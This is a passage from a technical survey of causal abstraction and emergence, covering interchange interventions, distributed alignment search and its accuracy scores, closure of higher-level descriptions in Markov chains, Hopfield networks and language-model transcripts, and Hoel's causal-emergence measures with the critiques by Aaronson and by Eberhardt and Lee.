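The network answers no to both original inputs, but each swap changes the answer to yes, as the circuit predicts. If H₁ and H₂ had carried only the final answer from one run to the other, the output would have stayed no.

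The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for this swap, and the network agrees with the circuit on all of them. Its output depends on the hidden units only through p and q, each of which is 0 when its pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise B₁ = 0, and exchanging one for the other never changes the output. This is conditional irrelevance again, now inside an algorithm with several variables.

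### When neurons do not line up with variables

Geiger and colleagues wrote these weights by hand. Training rarely produces such a tidy division, because individual neurons usually contribute to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can hide an algorithm. The network computes AND, so it should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden units hold a copy of the inputs that the weights have rotated by 20 degrees:

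- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose we match H₁ with the algorithm's record of the first input, and H₂ with its record of the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's H₁ with the source's. The algorithm would output "true", because both of its records would be 1. But the source's H₁ is 0.60 and the base's H₂ is 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The match fails even though the network solves the task perfectly.

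The failure comes from the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the hidden activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. When we swap the first and then undo the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Rotating the activations back is an example of a translation, an invertible function that describes the same system with different variables and loses no information. In abstraction-under-translation, a researcher first translates the low-level model, using a function called the alignment map, and then looks for a constructive abstraction of the result. This relation permits variables that spread over overlapping sets of neurons, which constructive abstraction alone forbids. How much abstraction-under-translation rules out depends on which alignment maps the researcher accepts. Allowing only rotations is fairly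 restrictive, while allowing every invertible function rules out very little.

Changing one rotated coordinate means changing several neurons at once, by amounts that depend on their current values. *Causal Abstraction* therefore extends the theory to interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant. As with ordinary interventions, Geiger and colleagues require that interventions on different variables have the same effect in any order, and that a later intervention on a variable cancels an earlier one.

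Even so, a translation can turn a simple high-level intervention into a strange low-level one. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality in which D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No part of this circuit holds the result for the second pair alone, but XNOR(D₁, D₂) always equals that result, so an invertible map turns this circuit into the original one. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, one must fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it compares only the second pair. The formal relation holds, but Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say this circuit implements the original algorithm.

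### Searching for an alignment

Nobody knows in advance which rotation will reveal an algorithm in a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments*, learns one. It has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm that solves the task, and choose which of its intermediate variables to look for.
2. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many of the rotated dimensions to assign to each variable. This fixes the partition.
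3. Train the rotation on many swaps. For each swap, run the network on a base and a source, rotate the layer's activations, overwrite the dimensions assigned to a variable with their values from the source, rotate back and let the network finish. The algorithm supplies the answer that the network ought to give after the swap. Training adjusts the rotation to make that answer more likely and leaves the network's weights alone.
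4. Test the finished rotation on swaps that it did not see in training.

If R is the rotation, P keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable and Q keeps all the others, then the network continues from the activations

h = R⁻¹(QR h_base + PR h_source).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's accuracy on the task. IIA becomes informative when the two inputs differ, especially when the algorithm predicts an answer that neither input would produce by itself.

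Before DAS, researchers tried groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search of one layer for the equality task would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds. With DAS, the researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with boundaries learned along with the rotation, and applies the modified method to Alpaca, a language model from Stanford.

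### The trained equality network

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons on hierarchical equality, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The networks answered perfectly, even on objects that weren't in the training data. The researchers then used DAS to test three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches, like the XNOR circuit. The second computes this only for the left pair and does the rest in the final step. The third stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three solve the task, so the networks' answers can't be used to tell them apart. The table gives the best IIA for each, where guessing would score about 0.5.

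| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, the network behaves as though it has separate variables for the two comparisons. The left-pair algorithm's high score is consistent with this, since dropping one variable from a correct algorithm should leave a correct, less detailed one. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity does no better than guessing. By the third layer none of the algorithms fits, perhaps because the network has already combined the two comparisons into one answer.

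The learned rotation accounted for most of the difference in scores. When Geiger and colleagues searched for groups of ordinary neurons in the first layer, the best score for the two-comparison algorithm was 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 0.73. A researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't use this algorithm.

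The published scores are the best of three attempts from different random starting points. They come from the swaps that trained the rotation, so they are not the held-out test of step 4, although the researchers also generated 19,200 swaps for testing. Overfitting seems unlikely because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers and the training set contained 640,000 examples. In a large language model, where a single layer has thousands of dimensions, a rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, so a held-out test matters much more.

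Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small networks, no rotation raised IIA. But IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search then had far more random structure to choose from. They took the experiment as a check that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure. It also shows that a score from a very wide layer needs to be compared with the score from a random network of the same size.

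### When the match is only approximate

Few abstractions of real systems are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that reduces grids of wind speeds and sea temperatures over the Pacific to two variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The model usefully predicts how wind affects temperature, but only approximately.

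To measure such errors, a researcher compares the two sides of the commuting condition and chooses a distance measure for the results, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the distances in one number. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the coarse-graining rounds every number down to the nearest ten. For 21 + 32, the low-level sum is 53, which rounds to 50, and the high-level sum is 20 + 30 = 50. For 27 + 38, the low-level sum is 65, which rounds to 60, but the high-level sum is still 50.

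The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, and zero otherwise. If all last digits are equally common, 45 out of 100 combinations cause an error, so the average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. Both figures are zero for someone who only adds numbers ending in 0 to 4, and both are 10 for someone who only adds numbers ending in 9. An average depends on how often each intervention comes up, while a maximum depends only on which interventions are allowed.

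Beckers and colleagues' measure uses the maximum, whereas IIA is an average. An IIA of 99% could mean that failures are scattered at random, or that the algorithm fails on every swap involving one rare type of request. This difference matters little for knowing how a model usually behaves, but it matters to someone worried about that type of request or about a user who seeks it out. However, when outputs are simply right or wrong, a single failure gives the worst possible score under the maximum, so an algorithm with an IIA of 99% looks no better than one with 51%. Geiger and colleagues suggest that people may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for some safety-critical inputs and can accept less elsewhere. A researcher could therefore take the maximum over the safety-critical inputs and the average over the rest.

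### Why a perfect score is not enough

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes perfect IIA for every variable as a sign that "all possible interventions produce the same effect" in the network and the algorithm. This claim is too strong unless "possible" covers only the swaps that IIA measures.

IIA compares only final outputs, whereas the commuting condition requires every high-level variable to have the right value. Suppose researchers swapped the "known entity" activations in Haiku and the reply changed as predicted. IIA would count the swap as a success even if its effect on the reply bypassed "can't answer". To find out whether it did, the researchers would have to inspect the "can't answer" features after the swap or test those features with separate swaps.

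The swaps also use only activations that some input produces. In the handwritten equality network, H₁ and H₂ can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the inputs are 0 or 1, and IIA over these values is perfect. Suppose we set them to (200, 0) while the second pair differs. B₁ is 1 only when the two units are equal, so here it is 0. Neither pair matches, and the circuit outputs yes. But p is 200 and q is 1, which makes Y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network outputs no. *Causal Abstraction* avoids the contradiction by leaving such activations without a translation, so the abstraction holds for the values that remain. Strong steering can push activations outside that range, where perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network agree.

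Even within that range, researchers usually test a sample. The handwritten network has 256 swaps for each pair, but the trained network takes lists of real numbers as inputs, so researchers can't try every swap on it. The meaning of a perfect score also depends on the alignment map, because a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit.

Finally, a variable can pass the test without being what its label suggests. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to the language model BERT after further training it to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, as "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Their algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in the ninth layer. But a further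 rotation split the dimensions that seemed to hold the relation between the words into two parts that stored the words' identities, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model was still carrying both words forward, although the algorithm's variable stands for a relation already computed. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, so its first layer does seem to hold the result of the comparison and not the objects themselves.

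## Descriptions that predict their own future without the underlying detail

When an assistant agrees to help someone write a program, the person expects it to keep helping over the next few turns. To support this expectation, a higher-level description has to predict its own later states. It can do this without lower-level detail if the higher-level process is dynamically decoupled, meaning that its next state depends only on its own past and not on which lower-level states realise it along the way. The centre of Robertson's kicked football is decoupled from the ball's molecules in this sense.

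### Fast changes within groups and slow changes between them

The economists Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied nearly decomposable systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong influences inside each group and weak ones between groups. They represented such a system as a set of independent groups, which describe the short run, plus an aggregate system with one variable per group, which describes the long run. Simon later condensed the idea into two propositions, which *Complex systems* (2011) quotes. In the short run each group behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them "in only an aggregate way".

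Simon's example, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, was heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. Suppose a building has two rooms separated by a thick wall, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles, so the four cubicles stand in a row. Each minute, heat flowing through a partition cools the warmer cubicle by 40% of the temperature difference and warms the cooler one by the same amount. Heat flowing through the wall does the same to the two cubicles that touch it, but by only 1% of their temperature difference.

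Both cubicles in the right-hand room start at 15°C. In the left-hand room, one cubicle starts at 30°C and the other at 20°C, averaging 25°C. If the cooler cubicle is next to the wall, it loses 0.05°C through the wall in the first minute. If the warmer one is next to the wall, it loses 0.15°C. So we can't predict how fast the room will cool from its average alone. By the fourth minute, however, heat flowing through the partition has almost evened out the temperatures of the two cubicles, and the loss through the wall is about 0.1°C per minute in either case. From then on, the two rooms' averages are enough to predict their own future values quite accurately. Most of the change is still to come, because the difference between the rooms takes over an hour to halve.

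The averages predict their own future only approximately, and only after the fast changes have died down. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to properties of the groups themselves. In the building, a thinner wall would make the averages less reliable, because more heat would cross it before the temperatures in the cubicles had evened out.

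### A chain with three states

A higher-level process can also be exactly decoupled. The simplest cases are Markov chains, in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next state. Consider a chain with states a, b and c, and two possible rules for what happens in b:

| Current state | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| b, equal chain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
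| b, unequal chain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Now suppose we lump a and b together and record only "ab" or "c". In the equal chain, the probability of moving from ab to c is 0.2 whether the chain is in a or b. a and b still behave differently, since a is more likely than b to lead to a, but this difference never affects the record. Someone who sees only the record can predict the record's future as well as someone who sees every state. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-state chain as its minimal example and shows that the lumped process is self-contained if a and b have the same probability of moving to c.

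In the unequal chain, the probability of moving to c is 0.2 from a and 0.4 from b. With these numbers, a and b are equally likely whenever the record shows ab, whatever came before. An observer who has only the record should therefore give c a probability of 0.3, however long the record is. An observer who can see the exact state would predict better, using 0.2 or 0.4, so the lower-level state now matters even when the higher-level variable is fixed.

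The difference also matters for interventions. In the unequal chain, "put the chain in ab" is an ambiguous instruction, just as "set total cholesterol to 200" is for a doctor. An experimenter who always chooses b will see the chain move to c at the next step twice as often as one who always chooses a. In the equal chain, the choice has no effect on the record.

The equal chain is strongly lumpable, meaning that the lumped record is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities however the original chain starts. The unequal chain is only weakly lumpable, because its record is a Markov chain if a and b start out equally likely, but not if the chain starts in a. Rosas and colleagues point out that most ways of grouping states destroy the Markov property, so lumpability of any kind is the exception.

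Exact closure doesn't require weak coupling. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random around a network of modules, with stronger links within modules than between them. The sequence of modules it visits is exactly self-contained because the walker's chance of moving to any particular other module is the same from every node in its current module. The building lacks this symmetry, since only one cubicle in each room touches the wall.

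### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues take ordinary software as their model. When a script adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They ask when a process that nobody designed has a similar level of description, and they define three kinds of closure.

*Informational closure* is about prediction. Let X be the lower-level process and Z the higher-level one. The mutual information I(U; V) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about V on average. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Z is informationally closed if

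I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length. In the equal chain, both sides come to 0.185 bits for the next step. In the unequal chain, the record's own past supplies 0.119 bits about the next step, while the past of the full chain supplies 0.136.

Rosas and colleagues define *causal closure* by comparing two machines that predict Z. Both are built by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future of Z. One machine groups the pasts of Z itself, and the other groups the pasts of X. The groups are called causal states, and together with the probabilities of moving between them they form the simplest machine that predicts Z as well as possible from those pasts. Z is causally closed if the two machines have matching states. For the unequal chain they do not match. The machine built from the record has two states, ab and c, while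 the machine built from the full chain needs three, because a and b give different probabilities for the record's future.

Z is *computationally closed* if the machine for Z is a coarse-graining of the machine for X. Someone with the lower-level machine could then get the higher-level one by merging some of its states, without going back to the data. Anil Seth, a co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description is not enough for emergence, and that one also wants to say something about the relationship between levels.

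Rosas and colleagues prove three theorems about these properties:

1. Informational and causal closure always occur together. If the lower-level past adds nothing to the prediction of Z, the higher level already contains every distinction that matters for its own future.
2. If Z depends only on the current state of X, causal closure implies computational closure. Coarse-graining the process and then building its machine gives the same result as building the machine and then coarse-graining it.
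3. Closure corresponds to lumpability of the lower-level causal states. Computationally closed levels correspond to weakly lumpable groupings, and informationally closed ones to strongly lumpable groupings, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle.

The unequal chain is a counterexample to the converse of the second theorem. Its record is computationally closed, because merging a and b in the lower-level machine gives the machine for the record, but it is not causally closed. The difference matters in practice because, by the third theorem, informational closure depends on the transition probabilities, whereas computational closure can also depend on how common each state is. If b became more common than a, the 0.3 in the unequal chain's record would no longer be right, but the 0.2 in the equal chain would be unaffected.

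The condition behind strong lumpability resembles the commuting condition of causal abstraction. Running the equal chain for one step from a particular state and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the state first and then running the lumped chain for one step. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the theory of causal states as a special case of causal abstraction. Closure is narrower because it concerns the future of one process, while a causal abstraction may also cover interventions on separate steps of an algorithm. Closure is still a demanding property. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) counts a level as well defined if it has closure.

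### A neural network with a closed level

One of the case studies by Rosas and colleagues is the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might retrieve a memory from a partial cue. Its n neurons are each on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores m patterns, each a list of n values of +1 or −1, and retrieves one by drifting towards it from a state that resembles it. The patterns determine the weights. If p_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ, the weight between neurons i and j is

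w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ.

At each step, neuron j receives an input h_j, the weighted sum of all the neurons' states. It then switches on with probability (1 + tanh βh_j)/2, where β controls how random the switching is.

For the higher level, Rosas and colleagues use the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern:

Z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ x_i.

The overlap is 1 if the state x equals the pattern, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Substituting the formula for the weights into the input gives

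h_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i = Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ.

Each neuron's chance of switching on depends on the current state only through the m overlaps, so two states with the same overlaps give the same probabilities for all later states. The overlaps are therefore informationally closed and, by the second theorem, also computationally closed.

In a network of four neurons that stores the single pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the states (1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) both have an overlap of 0.5 with the pattern, so every neuron receives an input of 0.5. With β = 2, each neuron switches on with probability 0.88, regardless of which neuron was off. In a network of a thousand neurons with five stored patterns, five overlaps would replace a thousand neuron states.

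This result is derived from the network's equations and relies on weights of exactly this form. With these weights, the neurons respond to only m features of the current state. Changing a single connection would usually make the next step depend on another detail, so the overlaps would be only approximately closed. Training doesn't build a language model's weights from a short list of patterns, so nobody can identify a closed level from the formula. Rosas and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the machines they would have to estimate may be very large.

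### Degrees of closure and the choice of variables

Their framework extends an earlier proposal by Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*. A higher-level process Z is dynamically independent of X if the past of X adds nothing to the prediction of Z beyond what the past of Z already provides. This is informational closure under another name, but Barnett and Seth also measure how far a process falls short of it. Their measure is the transfer entropy

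T = H(next Z | past of Z) − H(next Z | past of Z and X),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. T is zero for the equal chain and about 0.017 bits for the unequal one. It gives a researcher something to minimise when searching for a good higher-level variable. The search is necessary because, as Barnett and Seth argue, an arbitrary coarse-graining of a complex system will almost certainly not be independent. T does not measure how strongly a level's states determine one another, which is what the separate measure called effective information is for.

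Dynamical independence can account for an environment. If outside events influence both levels, one adds their past to both sides of the comparison, so that Z's failure to predict them doesn't count against its independence. Independence is also transitive, so if Z is independent of Y and Y is independent of X, then Z is independent of X.

An earlier version of the idea is based on Granger causality. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) calls this version causal independence. Despite its name, Granger causality is about prediction. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. For variables with a joint normal distribution, the standard measure of Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy.

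A higher-level description can be a Markov chain and still omit lower-level detail that would improve its predictions. Barnett and Seth remark that any coarse-grained variable that is a Markov chain automatically meets their criterion, but the unequal chain is a counterexample, and Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme one with four states. States 1 and 2 count as A, and states 3 and 4 count as B. From states 1 and 3 the system always moves to A, and from states 2 and 4 it always moves to B, landing on either of the two states there with equal probability. The sequence of As and Bs therefore looks like fair coin tosses, and its past doesn't help predict the next letter. The exact current state determines the next letter, so it provides one full bit of information that the sequence lacks.

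If a description is not closed, one can add variables until it is. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate*, use this idea to settle an old dispute in physics about whether quantities such as temperature belong to the world or only reflect what observers happen to measure. Observers begin with variables that they can measure and that interest them. If the history of those variables still helps to predict their future once the present values are known, the observers add more variables until it no longer does. Shalizi and Moore show that every starting point has exactly one coarsest closed refinement. On their account both sides of the dispute are partly right, because observers choose the starting variables and the dynamics of the system then determine how to refine them.

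Their procedure can detect that something is missing only from patterns in the record. It would stop at once on the four-state process, because a sequence of fair coin tosses has no pattern left to explain. Only a researcher with access to the lower level, or with some new measurement, would discover the missing distinction. Researchers who study neural networks have access to the lower level.

### Trivial closure and hidden causes

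A process can also be closed without being useful. Barnett and Seth give the example of a variable in a lower-level system that is pure random noise. Nothing in the system's past predicts the noise, so the full past predicts it no better than the noise's own past does, which makes it dynamically independent. They therefore avoid the word "autonomous", which to them suggests that a process also determines its own future. They still think finding such a variable can help, because researchers can then factor out the noise and see the rest of the system more clearly. Rosas and colleagues point out that the machine for a noise process has only one causal state and so performs no computation. They class the process with the constant description, which assigns the same value to every state. Shalizi and Moore also mention the constant description, noting that anyone can put all possible states into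 one big state and correctly predict that the system will stay there.

A more serious restriction is that, according to Rosas and colleagues, their causal states support claims about the effects of interventions only if X is fully observed. Otherwise, they say, the states should be understood in Granger's sense, as the best available predictors. Suppose that X is a record of barometer readings and storms that omits atmospheric pressure. Past readings and storms may predict future storms as well as anything in the record can, but forcing the barometer's needle down would not cause a storm. The test for closure compares Z only with the variables in X, so it can't detect a cause that X leaves out.

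The comparison can include every activation in a neural network, but it covers only the states that occur. As with interchange interventions, a result from ordinary runs may not hold under strong steering.

### The transcript of a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, adds each token it generates to the text before it scores the candidates for the next one. A sampling rule then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Programs usually store some activations for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

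One might suppose that these stored activations are a private memory, with information about the model's next moves that the text does not contain. But if the weights and the sampling rule stay fixed, the stored activations S are a function of the tokens T. The same tokens always give the same activations, so once T is known, S cannot reduce the uncertainty about the next token any further:

H(next token | T and S) = H(next token | T).

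The same holds at every later step if the user's messages and other outside inputs are treated as the environment, so the full transcript is informationally closed. The activations may well encode a plan that appears nowhere in the text, but running the model on the same text would produce the same plan.

This argument depends on three conditions. Identical tokens must produce identical activations, but in deployed systems numerical variation can make the activations differ slightly between runs. The transcript must include everything the model receives or generates, such as the developer's instructions, hidden reasoning and tool results, much of which a user never sees. The random draws must also count as chance, although a computer usually produces them with a deterministic program, and anyone who knew that program's internal state could predict the next token exactly.

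The closure also holds for only some interventions. A researcher who edits the transcript can find the effect by running the model on the edited text, without looking at the activations. But if the researcher steers the activations directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku's "known answer" features, the activations are no longer a function of the text.

The transcript is closed but too long for a usable prediction, and a short summary such as "the assistant has agreed to help" may not be closed. Let G = 1 if the assistant has agreed to the user's request and has not withdrawn, and G = 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant agreed at once to fix a spreadsheet in one conversation, and in another agreed, with several reservations, to explain how locks work for a scene in a novel. G is 1 in both, but the assistant may be much more likely to back out of the second. If so, G is not closed,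 just as "ab" is not closed in the unequal chain.

To test whether G is closed, a researcher would first choose a rule for determining G from a transcript, a time step, such as one turn, and a population of conversations. The researcher would then collect many transcripts in which G has had the same history, add the same next user message to each, and have the model continue each one many times. For each transcript, the share of continuations in which G remains 1 estimates the probability that the agreement lasts another turn. If G is closed, this probability is the same for every transcript. Suppose instead that it is 0.95 for half the transcripts and 0.65 for the other half. Someone who knew only the history of G would estimate it as 0.8, and knowing the exact transcript would remove another 0.11 bits of uncertainty on average. With 100 continuations per transcript, sampling error would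 typically be about 0.04 for a probability near 0.8, so a gap of 0.3 would be easy to detect.

This experiment doesn't require access to the activations. Because the transcript is closed, they can't contain anything about the future of G that the model's continuations of the same transcript wouldn't reveal. They may still help to show which detail of the conversation makes the difference. A researcher could also train a classifier to predict the next value of G from the activations. If it did better than predictions from the history of G alone, that would prove that G is not closed, but a failure to do better would prove little, because the classifier might have missed the relevant pattern.

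The definition covers futures of every length, so equal probabilities for the next turn are not enough. Two conversations might match on the next turn and then diverge on the fifth, when the user asks for the part of the task that the assistant had reservations about. The researcher would therefore have to run the continuations for several turns and vary the user's messages. The researcher would also have to check that the probabilities for G = 1 and G = 0 differ. If the assistant were just as likely to help after refusing as after agreeing, G could still be closed, as noise is, but knowing it would not help predict whether the assistant will help.

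If G fails, Shalizi and Moore's procedure suggests adding a variable, such as whether the assistant expressed reservations, then sorting the transcripts again and measuring how much of the spread in probabilities remains within each group. Each added variable makes the description more accurate but longer. Continuing to add variables would eventually reproduce the full transcript, so the researcher has to decide how much error is acceptable for the prediction.

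## Measures of causal emergence and their critics

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further than closure by claiming that a higher level can carry more causal information than the level beneath it. He and his co-authors introduced this idea in 2013 and called it causal emergence. Hoel (2016) compares the higher level to a map that is more informative than the territory. If he is right, a researcher who knows every activation in a network could still miss something about what causes its behaviour.

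### Effective information

Hoel's original measure is effective information (EI). Suppose a system has n states. An experimenter puts it into each state equally often, lets it take one step and records the next state. EI is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter chose and the state that followed:

EI = (1/n) Σₓ D(Pₓ ‖ P̄)

Pₓ gives the probabilities of the next state after the experimenter sets state x, and P̄ is the average of Pₓ over all n states. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Pₓ differs from P̄, in bits. EI is high when each state reliably leads to an outcome that the other states don't produce, and zero when every state has the same effect. Because the experimenter sets the states, EI measures the effects of interventions.

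One example is a system with four states. It moves from states 1, 2 and 3 to any of those three with equal probability, and it never leaves state 4. Setting the system to state 4 makes the next state certain, so D is 2 bits. Setting it to any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, so D is only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits.

If we group states 1 to 3 as A and rename state 4 as B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, EI is 1 bit. The grouped description contains less detail but has a higher EI, which is what Hoel means by causal emergence. In his original theory, the grouping with the highest EI is the level that best describes the system's causes.

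Hoel relates the gain to channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a noisy channel by choosing the best mix of signals. States 1, 2 and 3 are like three signals that the receiver can't tell apart, so a sender who uses all four states equally often gets less information through than the channel allows.

### The choice of interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the gain comes entirely from using different interventions at the two levels. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half the time. If the experimenter divides the other half evenly among states 1 to 3, each is set one sixth of the time. With these weights, D is 1 bit for every state, so the lower level also carries 1 bit. Conversely, setting all four states equally often means setting A three quarters of the time,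 and the grouped level then carries only 0.81 bits.

| Interventions | Lower level | Grouped level |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 bits at the top left with the 1 bit at the bottom right. Aaronson makes the same point with eight states, where the scores are 0.54 bits and 1 bit. With the same interventions at both levels, the higher level cannot carry more information than the lower one, because the exact state determines its group. Aaronson still allows for higher-level causes. His example is that he scratched his nose because it itched, which he considers compatible with his nose being made of particles.

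Hoel had already argued in 2016 that the experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that exists regardless of them, and that nature might supply similar interventions. He wrote *a primer on causal emergence* in response to Aaronson, whose criticism he attributes to a misunderstanding of the theory. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) adds that matching the interventions would make the measured link between a light switch and a bulb depend on the number of atoms in each. This is a reasonable defence of how people test switches, since an engineer flips a switch on and off equally often without counting the arrangements of atoms that realise each position. But it does not show that a description of the atoms would carry less information about the bulb.

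In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) argues that Hoel's approach supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what investigators can know. On this reading, a higher level can be more informative for someone choosing interventions even if it adds no causes to the world.

### Groups whose members behave differently

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, commend Hoel for a theory precise enough to criticise, but they object to its averages. To calculate the effect of setting a group, Hoel averages the effects of setting each member, with equal weights. This is harmless in the four-state example because states 1 to 3 have identical effects. Eberhardt and Lee construct a system in which the members of the group differ:

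| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so it counts as causal emergence under the original theory. But state 1 leads to state 3 twice as often as state 2 does, so the merged description is not closed, and "put the system in the merged state" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 200". Averaging hides this ambiguity because it assumes that the experimenter chooses the two states equally often. Eberhardt and Lee add that if one realiser of a state leaves a caged animal alive and another kills it, the averaged intervention leaves the animal half-dead.

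The recommended level can also depend on how often someone observes the system. In another of their examples, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half the time, and state 3 leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Merging 1 and 2 gives a closed description over any number of steps. The merger raises EI from 0.28 to 0.31 bits over one step but lowers it from 0.052 to 0.049 bits over two. Under the theory, someone who looks at every step should therefore merge the states, but someone who looks at every other step should not.

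Eberhardt and Lee trace these problems to the uniform distribution, which the experimenter adds and the system may never follow. They would rely only on the effects of each intervention, grouping together states whose effects are the same or very similar. In their view, a high EI shows at most what a system could do if it received the right mix of inputs.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel now agrees that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind EI. He also faults his original theory for selecting a single best level, since brains and computers seem to work at several. In its information-theoretic form, his new theory scores each level by its determinism (how reliably a state leads to a particular next state) and its specificity (the extent to which different states lead to different next states). Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. With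 uniform interventions, the score equals EI divided by log₂ n, the highest EI possible with n states.

In the four-state example, the lower level scores 0.81/2, or 0.41, and the grouped level scores 1. Hoel says that gains can appear even when the interventions match, and they do here. With the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the lower level scores 0.5, so grouping still gains 0.5. Both levels carry 1 bit, but naming one of four states takes 2 bits and naming one of two groups takes only 1. The revised score thus measures how much of a description's detail makes a causal difference. The grouped level's higher score is a good reason to prefer that description, but someone who knows the exact state can still predict the next group with certainty.

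The revised theory detects gains that EI does not. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and at each step it moves to any state in its current group with equal probability. EI is 1 bit at both levels, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1. The gain shrinks as the system becomes more likely to stay in its current state, and disappears when it always does.

Hoel also follows a series of groupings from the finest to the coarsest and records the gain at each step. He calls the spread of these gains emergent complexity. He compares two eight-state systems. Emergent complexity was 1.67 bits in the one where most of the gain came from the last grouping, and 2.07 bits in the one where intermediate groupings contributed more. In this theory, higher levels add to the causal contribution of the lower level. The original theory reversed Kim's argument by allowing higher levels to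 exclude that contribution.

Applying the theory to a real network would be difficult, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and Hoel relies on shortcuts for larger systems. A network's inputs and weights also determine its activations, apart from numerical variation and the random choice of tokens. Any gain from grouping activations would therefore have to come mainly from different activations having the same effect. Researchers can test for this directly by swapping one activation for another in the same group.

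### Comparing a whole with its parts

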